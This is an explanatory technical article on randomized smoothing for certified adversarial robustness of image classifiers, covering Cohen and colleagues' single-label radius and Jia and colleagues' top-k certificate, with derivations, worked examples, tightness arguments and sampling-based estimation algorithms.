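# Certified robustness for top-k predictions and graph structure under randomized smoothing

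## How randomized smoothing certifies a single label

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier whose output provably stays the same under small changes to its input. A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to an input, such as a photograph. The method runs an existing classifier on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise, and returns the label with the most votes. The vote shares also yield a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the winner. Researchers first developed this method for photographs and a single label. They later extended it to classifiers that return the k most likely labels, and to graphs, where an attacker adds or deletes connections between nodes. Both extensions reuse much of the single-label proof.

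### Why a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker designs to make a classifier fail. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) repeats the classic example of a small sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign.

Most early defences were empirical, meaning that their designers attacked them and reported them as robust when the attacks failed. But one technique's failure to find an adversarial input does not mean that another would fail too, as Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning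 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a change to the pixels raises the classifier's error fastest. A defence can hide that direction without removing the vulnerable inputs, and an attacker who knows this can work around it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists ten detection methods that were defeated by attacks adapted to them, followed by those seven defences and thirteen more from 2018 to 2020.

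Adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data, has held up better in tests, but it does not prove that a network is robust. By 2019, other methods could prove this, but the exact ones only worked on networks of moderate size, and the approximate ones did not scale to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, whereas smoothing did.

### Noise and a vote

Later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The first two of its four steps only set up the new classifier.

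The first step is to choose a noise distribution. For images, Cohen and colleagues use Gaussian noise, adding an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each pixel value. They use the same σ for every input. A larger σ lets the proof cover larger attacks, but it also obscures more of the image, so accuracy falls.

Step two is to define the smoothed classifier. Call the existing model the base classifier, f, and write ε for the random noise. The label probability of a label c is the probability that f outputs c on the noisy input x + ε. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest label probability:

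g(x) = the label c that maximizes Pr(f(x + ε) = c)

The proof doesn't depend on how f works internally, so f can be any classifier, including a neural network of any size. But g works well only if f can classify noisy inputs. A network trained only on clean photographs often fails on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues train f on images with noise at the same σ that g uses.

### Bounding the vote after an attack

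Step three contains the main argument of the proof. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x. The smoothed classifier then votes over noisy inputs centred on x + δ instead of x. If δ is small compared with σ, the two noise distributions mostly overlap. We know how often f returns the top label on noisy copies of x, and we want to find the minimum frequency with which it could return that label on noisy copies of x + δ.

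Since we assume nothing about f, we have to consider every base classifier that fits the label probability measured before the attack. Lee and colleagues minimize the label's probability after the attack over all such classifiers, and the minimum is the worst-case bound.

The search covers infinitely many classifiers, but the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, solves it. The worst-case f returns the top label on the required share of the clean cloud while making that label as rare as possible in the attacked cloud. It assigns the label first to the noisy inputs whose likelihood under the clean input is highest relative to their likelihood under the attacked one, then to inputs for which this ratio is lower, until it reaches the required share.

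Suppose the noisy inputs fall into three groups, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the clean cloud and 30%, 30% and 40% of the attacked cloud. Each group is a likelihood-ratio region, meaning that every noisy input in it is the same number of times likelier under the clean input than under the attacked one. Here the ratios are 2, 1 and 1/4. Suppose also that f returns the top label on 85% of the clean cloud. In the worst case, that 85% comes from the groups with the highest ratios, because they cover the least of the attacked cloud. The whole first group supplies 60 points and covers 30% of the attacked cloud, and the second group supplies the other 25 points and covers 25%. Any f that returns the top label on 85% of the clean cloud therefore returns it on at least 55% of the attacked cloud. This is more than half, so the attack cannot change the vote.

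The Neyman-Pearson lemma concerns statistical tests. Suppose a statistician must decide whether a noisy image came from the clean input or the attacked one, and may raise a false alarm on at most 10% of clean images. The rule that catches the most attacked images within that limit is a likelihood-ratio test, which divides the image's likelihood under the attacked input by its likelihood under the clean input and raises the alarm when the ratio passes a threshold. We can treat f as a test too, counting any label other than the top one as an alarm. If f returns the top label on 90% of noisy copies of the clean input, its false-alarm rate is 10%, so it cannot raise the alarm on attacked copies more often than the likelihood-ratio test does. With Gaussian noise and an attack of length σ, that test catches about 39% of attacked copies, so the top label keeps at least about 61% of the vote.

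Gaussian noise makes the calculation short because the likelihood ratio depends only on how far a noisy input lies along the direction of δ. The likelihood-ratio regions are flat slices at right angles to δ, and the worst base classifier is a linear one, with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. What remains is a calculation with the one-dimensional normal distribution. Let p_A be a lower bound on the top label's probability and p_B an upper bound on the probability of every other label. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹ its inverse, and ‖δ‖ the length of the attack, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (the ℓ2 norm). After the attack,

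top label's probability ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

any other label's probability ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

The top label stays ahead as long as the first expression exceeds the second, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This R is the certified radius. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, then Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.282 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, so R = 0.25 × 2.927, or about 0.73. Under an attack of length 0.5, the top label's probability is at least 61% and every other label's is at most 26%. At length 0.73 the two bounds meet at 43%, so the proof doesn't cover longer attacks. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an attack of that length could change one pixel by about 187 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 6 levels each.

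Cohen and colleagues also prove that this certificate is tight: no one can enlarge it without assuming something about the base classifier. For any attack longer than R, they construct a base classifier that matches the measured bounds but whose smoothed version changes its output under that attack. When there are two labels, this is the opponent's linear classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) specifies that the certificate is the tightest one available to someone who knows only the label probability under the noise.

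A tight certified radius can still be far smaller than the true robust radius of a particular classifier. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, so no attack can change it, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. This happens because many base classifiers share the same label probability, and the radius has to hold for the worst of them. The certificate depends only on the label probability, which is also why it applies to any classifier without modification (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026).

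### Estimating the votes

No one can compute the label probabilities of a large neural network exactly, so step four estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and guess the top label. Then they run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often it returns that label. They use fresh copies because the guessed label may have come out on top partly by luck, and reusing the first copies could make its estimated probability too high.

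A raw vote share may lie above the true probability, so it can't be used as p_A. Certification instead uses the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which turns a count into a lower bound that holds with confidence 1 − α. If the label came up m times in n draws, the bound is the probability at which a count of m or more would occur only a fraction α of the time. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives this bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1. The interval is one-sided because only an overestimate of p_A could make the certificate false.

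Cohen and colleagues set p_B = 1 − p_A, as if one other label received all the remaining votes, which they found is usually close to the truth. The formula for the radius then simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If p_A is not above one half, the procedure abstains and returns no label or radius.

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and the top label gets 90,500 of 100,000 votes. The lower bound on its probability is about 0.902, and the certified radius is about 0.65. With 905 of 1,000 votes, the same share, the bound drops to about 0.87 and the radius to about 0.57. Even if all n = 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is α^(1/n), or about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

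Predicting a label without a radius takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues take the two labels with the most votes and test whether a fair coin could have produced the split. If it plausibly could, the procedure abstains. At α = 0.001, it abstains on a split of 60 to 40 but not on one of 70 to 30. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong anyway. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate.

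In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still list tens of thousands of noisy runs per input and the need to train on noise as the main practical obstacles to randomized smoothing. They replace much of the sampling with an analytic calculation and report a nearly tenfold reduction in computation per input.

### From differential privacy to the tight radius

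This proof was the third attempt. Lecuyer and colleagues started from differential privacy, which limits how much one record in a database can change the output of a computation. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If noise guarantees that a small change to the image multiplies the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor, plus a small allowance, then a label with a wide enough lead must keep it. Their defence, PixelDP, was the first certified one to scale to a large ImageNet network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. They worked out the smallest divergence that could change the leading label and compared it with the divergence between the noise distributions around the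 clean and attacked images, which for Gaussian noise grows with (‖δ‖/σ)². Both proofs use an inequality that is not tight, so they always understate the smoothed classifier's robustness. Cohen and colleagues obtained a tight bound by working directly with the worst base classifier. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10, the three formulas give radii of about 0.20, 0.52 and 0.64.

### Certified accuracy

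A radius applies to only one input, so researchers judge a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at a given attack size, which is the share of test cases that are correct and certified at that size. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each and α = 0.001.

| Noise level σ | No attack | Attack size 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
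| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%. The zeros occur because sampling limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 in the first row and 1.9 in the second. These figures are approximate because each certificate has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues also computed a corrected lower bound and found almost no difference.

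The table also shows that the guarantee can reduce accuracy. Certifying any image at size 2.0 requires σ = 1.00 here, and at that noise level the classifier mislabels more than half of the images even without an attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that certified radii are typically smaller than imperceptible perturbations, so the guarantee may not cover some attacks that people cannot see.

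### What the guarantee leaves open

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. A very small perturbation may still change the base classifier's prediction, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

A certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, stresses that the method guarantees only that the output will not change within the radius. A smoothed classifier that confidently mistakes a wolf for a dog gets a large certified radius for "dog". Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified predictions that are also correct.

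With sampling, the certificate holds with confidence 1 − α, and more samples can shrink α but never bring it to zero. An attacker can also exploit the sampling to deny the user an answer. A perturbation just inside the radius does not change the true top label but may leave it barely ahead, and then the prediction procedure, which relies on a sample, will often abstain.

The counting argument also requires the base classifier to behave the same way on every call. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that outputs one label for its first million calls and another label after that. Any sample from the first million calls would produce a false certificate. The paper also constructs a simple classifier that receives wrong certificates because of floating-point rounding, and proposes a sampling method that avoids the rounding problem.

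### One label, continuous input

This setting makes two further assumptions that fail in other settings. The first is that the classifier returns a single label. The proof compares the top label with one rival at a time, which is enough because the label loses its place as soon as any rival overtakes it. When a classifier returns k labels, a label drops out only after k others overtake it, and the votes are split among those k.

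The other assumption is that the input is continuous. Gaussian noise can move a pixel value by any amount, but an edge in a graph is either present or absent, and adding 0.3 to it means nothing, so noise on a graph has to add or delete whole edges. The likelihood ratio then takes only a limited number of values, as in the example with the three groups, and the formula with Φ no longer applies.

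## The top-k certificate under Gaussian noise

Many classifiers return a short list of labels instead of one. Web search and commercial image-labelling services, for example, show users several answers, and the right answer can be useful even in third place. Jia and colleagues (ICLR 2020) extended the certificate to such lists. Their smoothed classifier returns the top-k prediction, which is the set of the k labels with the largest label probabilities. Their theorem gives a certified radius for a single label l, which stays in the set under any attack shorter than that radius.

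The setting is otherwise the same as for a single label, with Gaussian noise, attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm, and any base classifier f. The label l doesn't have to be the most likely one. If the true label of a photograph ranks second, the single-label method cannot certify it, but the top-3 certificate may still give it a positive radius.

### When a label drops out

Since l leaves the top k only when k rivals have overtaken it, it is enough to prove that no k rivals can all do so at once. In other words, every set of k rivals must contain at least one that ends up below l. Write P(i) for the probability that f returns label i on noisy copies of the attacked input. The aim is then

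P(l) > the largest value, over all sets of k rivals, of the smallest P(i) in the set

The right-hand side is the probability of the k-th strongest rival after the attack. When k = 1, each set contains a single rival, and the condition requires l to have a higher probability than the strongest one.

The proof needs a lower bound on the left-hand side and an upper bound on the right-hand side. The lower bound comes straight from the single-label proof. If p_l is a lower bound on l's label probability before the attack, then

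P(l) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The upper bound takes a new argument.

### Why separate bounds are wasteful

Bounding each rival label separately, as the single-label proof does, gives a valid certificate, but the certified radius is often smaller than the largest one provable from the same information.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and, for now, that the label probabilities are known exactly. Label l has probability 0.40, the next three most likely labels have 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the remaining 0.10 is spread thinly over many others. Under an attack of length 0.25, the probability of l stays at or above 0.226. Taken one at a time, the probabilities of the next three labels can rise to at most 0.431, 0.296 and 0.217. These four figures add up to 1.17, so no base classifier can produce them all at once.

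The separate bounds conflict because each one assigns its rival the same noisy inputs. A rival gains most if f returns it on the noisy inputs that lie furthest in the direction of the attack. With this attack, a noisy input two standard deviations in that direction becomes about 2.4 times as likely, one level with the original input becomes 0.88 times as likely, and one a standard deviation behind it becomes about half as likely. But f returns only one label for each noisy input, so if it returns one rival throughout the outermost region, it can return the others only in regions where they gain less.

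### Bounding a group of rivals

Jia and colleagues therefore bound the joint probability of a group of rivals. Take any group S and ask only whether f returns a label in S. This is a yes-or-no question about the noisy input, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to any such question, regardless of how many labels count as a "yes". *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes smoothing in similarly general terms, as a way of certifying the average of any bounded function of the noisy input. If the upper bounds on the rivals in S add up to Q before the attack, then after the attack

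probability that f returns a label in S ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q) + ‖δ‖/σ)

A result that Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote gives the same bound more directly. For any function with values between 0 and 1, an attack of length ‖δ‖ changes Φ⁻¹ of the function's average over the noise by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Here the function equals 1 when f returns a label in S and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the three rivals start with a combined probability of 50%. The attack of length 0.25 can raise this to at most 69.1%, compared with the 94.4% that the separate bounds allow.

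The next step goes from the group to its weakest member. The smallest number in a group is never larger than the average, so three rivals that share at most 69.1% cannot all have more than about 23.0%. The group can also leave some rivals out. If S contains t of the k rivals, then

smallest P(i) among the k rivals ≤ smallest P(i) in S ≤ average P(i) in S ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q) + ‖δ‖/σ) / t

This holds for every group S within the k, so the proof can use the group with the lowest bound. In the example, the weakest rival alone gives 21.7%, the two weakest together give 43.1% / 2 = 21.5%, and all three give 23.0%, so the lowest bound is 21.5%. Since l keeps at least 22.6%, at least one of the two weakest rivals must fall below it, and l stays in the top three.

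A set of ten rivals has 1,023 non-empty groups, but the proof needs only ten of them, one for each size. For each size t, the lowest bound comes from the t rivals with the smallest probabilities, because the bound rises with Q.

The certificate must show that l is safe against every set of k rivals. It is enough to check the k rivals with the largest upper bounds, since replacing any of them with one with a smaller upper bound can only lower the sums.

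### The equation for the radius

Let q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ q_k be the upper bounds on the k strongest rivals, listed from the weakest of them to the strongest. Let Q_t = q₁ + … + q_t be the sum of the t smallest. The certified radius R is the solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = the minimum, over t = 1, …, k, of Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q_t) + R/σ) / t

The left side is the worst-case bound on l, and the right side is the best available upper bound on its k-th strongest rival. As R grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they meet at exactly one value of R. Any attack shorter than that value leaves l above the bound.

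The condition can also be solved for each t separately, without the minimum, which gives a radius R_t. The certified radius is the largest of R₁, …, R_k, because l only has to beat one of the k averages to stay in the set.

When k = 1, the only possible value of t is 1, and the equation becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q₁) + R/σ)

Since Φ is strictly increasing, its arguments must be equal, which gives R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(q₁)). This is the radius Cohen and colleagues derived. For t = 2 or more, the division by t prevents us from equating the arguments this way, and the equation has no closed-form solution. Binary search can still find R to any desired precision.

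With no attack, t = 1 gives the lowest bound, because the average of several rivals cannot be below the weakest of them. So R is positive exactly when p_l exceeds q₁. Grouping helps only once the attack is strong enough for the rivals to compete for the outermost region. Jia and colleagues say that a negative R means l is not in the top k even without an attack. This is true if the probabilities are exact, but if p_l and the q's are only bounds, a negative R may just mean that the bounds are too loose to certify a label that is in the top k.

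### A worked example

This example uses the same numbers as before: σ = 0.5, p_l = 0.40, rivals at 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and k = 3. The required normal values are Φ⁻¹(0.40) = −0.253, Φ⁻¹(0.10) = −1.282, Φ⁻¹(0.25) = −0.674 and Φ⁻¹(0.50) = 0.

For t = 1, applying the single-label formula to the weakest of the three rivals gives R₁ = 0.25 × (−0.253 + 1.282) = 0.257.

For t = 2, the sum is Q₂ = 0.25, and the equation is Φ(−0.253 − R/σ) = Φ(−0.674 + R/σ) / 2. At R/σ = 0.521, the left side is 21.9% and the right side is half of 43.9%, so the two agree and R₂ = 0.260.

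For t = 3, the sum is Q₃ = 0.50, and the equation is Φ(−0.253 − R/σ) = Φ(R/σ) / 3. Both sides equal 22.9% at R/σ = 0.488, which gives R₃ = 0.244.

| Rivals in the group | Joint probability before the attack | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.257 |
| 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.260 |
| 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.244 |

The certified radius is the largest of the three, about 0.260. Certifying that l stays in first place means comparing it with the rival at 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.25 × (−0.253 + 0.674) = 0.105. The radius for staying in the top three is about two and a half times as large.

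Grouping rivals makes a difference for an attack of length 0.258. The attack could lower label l to 22.1% and raise the weakest rival, considered alone, to 22.2%, so the bound for t = 1 no longer certifies l. But the two weakest rivals together cannot exceed 43.7%, so one of them must have at most 21.9%, which is below l's minimum of 22.1%.

In this example, grouping adds only about 1% to the radius because the rivals are so uneven. For k = 2, the relevant rivals are at 0.25 and 0.15, and grouping them doesn't help, because the weaker one alone gives a radius of 0.196 and the pair gives 0.179. Grouping helps most when the rivals are evenly matched. If l has 0.30, five rivals have 0.12 each, and k = 5, with σ still at 0.5, bounding the rivals separately gives a radius of 0.163, while grouping all five gives 0.247, about 50% more.

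### Tightness

Jia and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified without further assumptions about the base classifier. In their second theorem, they construct, for any attack δ longer than R, a base classifier that satisfies all the probability bounds but whose smoothed version drops l from the top k under that attack.

For a single label, Cohen and colleagues use a short construction that divides the noise distribution with two flat boundaries perpendicular to δ. The top label gets the region furthest from the attack, one rival gets the outermost region on the attacked side, and other labels fill the gap between them. With k rivals, the outermost region has to be divided so that each of them ranks above l. Most of the proof goes into showing that such a division exists, which isn't obvious.

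Let τ be the value of t that gives the lowest bound for this attack. The τ weakest of the k rivals share the outermost region, which has probability Q_τ under the clean input. The proof divides this region so that each of these τ rivals gets its allowed probability before the attack and exactly 1/τ of the region's probability after it.

It places the strongest of these τ rivals first. Imagine a slice of the region that contains exactly this rival's share of the clean cloud, and slide it from the outer edge to the inner edge. At the outer edge, its probability after the attack is at least the required share, and at the inner edge it is at most that share. Both facts follow from the choice of τ as the value with the lowest average. The probability changes continuously as the slice moves, so the intermediate value theorem guarantees a position where it is exactly right. (The theorem says that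 a continuous quantity that starts above a value and ends below it must equal that value somewhere in between.)

The proof then removes this slice and continues by induction, placing the next rival's slice in what remains of the region. A slice may have a gap where an earlier one was removed, so one label can occupy two separate bands. The proof places the k − τ stronger rivals in the region just inside, and a similar induction shows that each can get at least as large a share after the attack as the weaker ones.

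In the worked example, τ is 2. At an attack length of 0.260, the outermost quarter of the clean cloud grows to 43.9% of the attacked one, so each of the two weakest rivals needs 21.9%. A slice for the rival at 0.15 would get 30.3% at the outer edge and 21.6% at the inner edge, so the right position lies close to the inner edge. Starting from the side towards the attack, the finished classifier looks like this:

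| Region of the clean cloud | Label returned there | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost 9.2%, plus a thin band of 0.8% further in | Rival at 0.10 | 10% | 21.9% |
| The 15% between these two pieces | Rival at 0.15 | 15% | 21.9% |
| The next 25% | Rival at 0.25 | 25% | 26.0% |
| The next 10% | All other labels | 10% | 8.2% |
| The last 40%, furthest from the attack | l | 40% | 21.9% |

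At this length, l ties with the two weakest rivals. If the attack is any longer, l falls below all three and leaves the set. The slices are perpendicular to δ, so the worst-case classifier depends on the direction of attack. The theorem does not show that a single classifier fails in every direction.

The second theorem has two conditions. First, p_l + q₁ + … + q_k must be at most 1, because otherwise the slices for l and its k rivals would have to overlap. Second, p_l plus the upper bounds on all the other labels must be at least 1, because the classifier has to return some label on the rest of the cloud without exceeding any label's bound. In the example, the first sum is 0.90, so the first condition holds, and the second holds if the bounds on the remaining labels add up to at least 0.10.

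Both conditions hold when the label probabilities are known exactly, since these add up to 1. In practice, sampling gives only confidence bounds on the probabilities, and either condition can then fail. The second can fail if p_l is too far below l's true probability, but p_l can then be replaced with 1 minus the sum of the other labels' upper bounds, which is a higher lower bound and still valid. The first can fail if the upper bounds are loose. Cohen and colleagues have a similar condition for one label, p_A + p_B ≤ 1, and point out that it loses no generality, because if it fails, replacing p_B with 1 − p_A gives a valid bound and a larger radius. Similarly, for a list, if the sum Q_t is larger than 1 − p_l, it can be replaced with 1 − p_l, which is a tighter upper bound on the group's joint probability.

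The gap between a tight certificate and the true robust radius depends on the classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier doesn't change it, and that their formula then gives the exact distance from the input to the decision boundary. The worst-case classifier in that case is an ordinary one. In the top-k example it is stranger, because one label occupies two separate bands with another label between them. A trained network is unlikely to behave like that along the direction of an attack, so real classifiers may keep l in the set well beyond the certified radius, but we cannot prove this from the label probabilities alone.

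### What could give a larger radius

Tightness applies to certificates that use only Gaussian noise and the bounds on the label probabilities. A proof that uses more information could certify more, and researchers have tried several kinds in single-label smoothing.

One kind of extra information is the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which measures how fast a label probability changes as the input moves. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that knowing the gradient as well as the probability can help because it rules out some of the classifiers the certificate would otherwise have to cover, possibly including the worst one. But *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derived the best possible certificate from the two together and found only modest improvements, which it calls a meaningful negative result because the bounds are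 tight. Estimating the size of the gradient also requires many samples, because the number needed grows in proportion to the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* instead measures the label probabilities under a second noise distribution. This still requires only the labels that f returns, so f can remain a black box. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) bases a new radius on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. According to the paper, much of the potential for tighter certificates comes from knowing this limit near the particular input.

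According to *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, existing certificates effectively reduce the problem to two classes, the top label and everything else. The same reduction works for lists if the threshold for l's share of the votes is lowered from one half to 1/(k + 1). But this ignores how the remaining votes are divided among the rivals, which the equation of Jia and colleagues takes into account.

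Jia and colleagues leave open which noise gives the largest top-k radius and what the tight radius is for other measures of attack size, such as the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) and the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute change). *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) still certifies that a label beats the weakest of any k rivals, but replaces Gaussian noise with randomized ablation, which blanks out most of the pixels.

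### What the certificate says about the list

The certificate guarantees that l stays in the set, but not that it keeps its place there. In the worked example, an attack of length 0.15 could move l from first place to second, and one of length 0.25 could move it to third. Computing the radius for several values of k gives a limit on how far l can fall:

| Guaranteed place of l | Attack shorter than |
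|---|---|
| First | 0.105 |
| Second or better | 0.196 |
| Third or better | 0.260 |

This table covers only one label and does not show how the others are ordered. Jia and colleagues list the robustness of the whole ranking as future work.

The certificate for l also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the set stays the same. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, point out that this matters when the true label is unknown. Jia and colleagues certify the true label of each test image in their experiments, which they can look up, but someone classifying a new photograph doesn't know which of the k labels is correct. Certifying only the most likely one would defeat the purpose of a list, because any of the k could be correct.

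Leino and Fredrikson describe a straightforward solution, which is to compute a radius for each of the k labels and take the smallest. Below that radius, all k labels stay in the set, so the set cannot change. In the example, the top three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, and their radii are 0.260, 0.152 and 0.061, so the set has a certified radius of only 0.061. The third label's radius is the smallest because its probability is close to the next label's, which is 0.10.

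The radius for the whole set is smaller than the 0.105 within which l is certain to stay in first place. Under an attack of length 0.08, the certificate guarantees the top label but not the set of three. Leino and Fredrikson make this point about classifiers in general. Any classifier that is top-1 correct is also top-2 correct, but a classifier whose top label is robust may still have a top-2 set that an attacker can change. They conclude that requiring the top-k set to stay unchanged for a fixed k is not a relaxed version of single-label robustness. Their alternative requires the set to stay unchanged for at least one size between 1 and a chosen maximum K. The example meets that standard under the attack of length 0.08 because the set containing only l cannot change.

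## Estimating the probabilities, and the certified top-k accuracy measured

Jia and colleagues give two algorithms for applying the top-k certificate to a neural network, both using a sample of noisy copies of the input. PREDICT returns the input's top-k set, and CERTIFY returns a certified radius for one label.

### PREDICT

PREDICT runs the base classifier on n noisy copies, counts how often each label comes up, and lists the k + 1 most frequent labels in order. It then compares each of the first k labels with the next one down, using a binomial test of whether a fair coin could have produced the split between their counts. PREDICT returns the first k labels if every test gives a p-value of α or less, and otherwise abstains. With k = 1, the only test is between the top label and the runner-up, as in the single-label procedure.

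If the classifier from the earlier worked example labels 1,000 noisy copies of an input, its four most likely labels might get 400, 250, 150 and 100 votes. For k = 3 and α = 0.001, the tests of 400 against 250 and of 250 against 150 pass easily. But the test of 150 against 100 has a p-value of about 0.002, because a fair coin would split 250 votes at least that unevenly about twice in 1,000 tries. This is above α, so PREDICT abstains. With 2,000 copies and the same vote shares, the p-value falls to about 0.00001, and PREDICT returns the three top labels.

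Each of the k tests uses the full α. A 2019 theorem by Kenneth Hung and William Fithian on verifying rankings shows that the chance of all the tests passing when the set is wrong is still at most α. However, the procedure is stricter than a set requires because it also tests the order within the list. If two labels get 450 and 440 votes and the third gets 50, the top-2 set is obvious, but PREDICT abstains because the votes don't establish which of the two comes first.

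### CERTIFY

CERTIFY takes the label l to certify as an input, so it doesn't need a separate sample to guess it. It counts the votes for each label on n noisy copies and uses the counts to compute a lower bound p_l on the probability of l and upper bounds on the probabilities of the other labels. For each t from 1 to k, it adds up the t smallest of the k largest upper bounds and caps the sum at 1 − p_l.

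The remaining step is to solve the radius equation for each t by binary search, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the solution. The search stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width μ, which Jia and colleagues set to 0.00001. It returns the lower end, so rounding can only make the certified radius slightly too small. Starting from an interval of width 1, the search takes 17 halvings, a negligible amount of computation compared with 100,000 runs of a neural network.

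CERTIFY returns the largest of the k radii, or abstains if none is positive. A radius it returns is valid with probability at least 1 − α.

### Two estimators

Jia and colleagues give two ways to compute the bounds. BinoCP computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound for l alone and uses 1 − p_l as the upper bound for every other label. SimuEM computes a lower bound for l and a separate upper bound for each of the other c − 1 labels.

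All c of SimuEM's bounds have to hold at once. If each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, then with 1,000 labels the chance that at least one was wrong could be large. SimuEM therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which gives each bound an error chance of α/c. The chance that any bound fails is then at most the sum of these c chances, which is α. Each vote counts for only one label, so the errors are related, but this limit still holds.

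Jia and colleagues considered two well-known statistical methods for bounding many proportions together and found both unsuitable. Goodman's method, from 1965, relies on a chi-square test that needs an expected count of at least five for each label. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels have probabilities so close to zero that their expected counts are below five even in a large sample. Sison and Glaz's method, from 1995, has a confidence level of only approximately 1 − α, so the true level could be slightly lower than the 1 − α a certificate needs.

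SimuEM gives larger radii than BinoCP when the votes are divided, but smaller radii when l has nearly all of them. The table shows three cases with 100,000 noisy copies, 1,000 labels, σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and k = 3. Any remaining votes are spread thinly over the other labels.

| Votes for l | Votes for its three strongest rivals | Radius with BinoCP | Radius with SimuEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 25,000, 15,000 and 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
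| 15,000 | 40,000, 25,000 and 10,000 | none | 0.05 |
| 99,000 | 700, 200 and 50 | 1.48 | 1.47 |

The reason is easiest to see from a formula. Under BinoCP, the cap makes every group's joint bound equal to 1 − p_l, so the largest group, t = k, always gives the best radius. At that radius, l's worst-case share equals one k-th of everything else. The two shares add up to 1, so l must have exactly 1/(k + 1), and in this special case the equation does have a closed solution:

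R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1)))

For k = 3, BinoCP treats all the votes that label l did not get as if they were split equally among three rivals. It therefore can't certify l if its probability is below 25%, however weak the real rivals are. In the first row of the table, the equal split gives each of the three rivals about 20%, although the weakest of the real ones has only 10%.

When l has 99% of the votes, the rivals share very few, and Jia and colleagues explain that 1 − p_l is then already a good estimate for them. In the third row, SimuEM's bounds on the three rivals add up to more than 1 − p_l, so the cap applies to it as well. The two methods then differ only in p_l, and SimuEM's is lower because the Bonferroni correction makes the margin of error about 50% wider with 1,000 labels and about 20% wider with 10.

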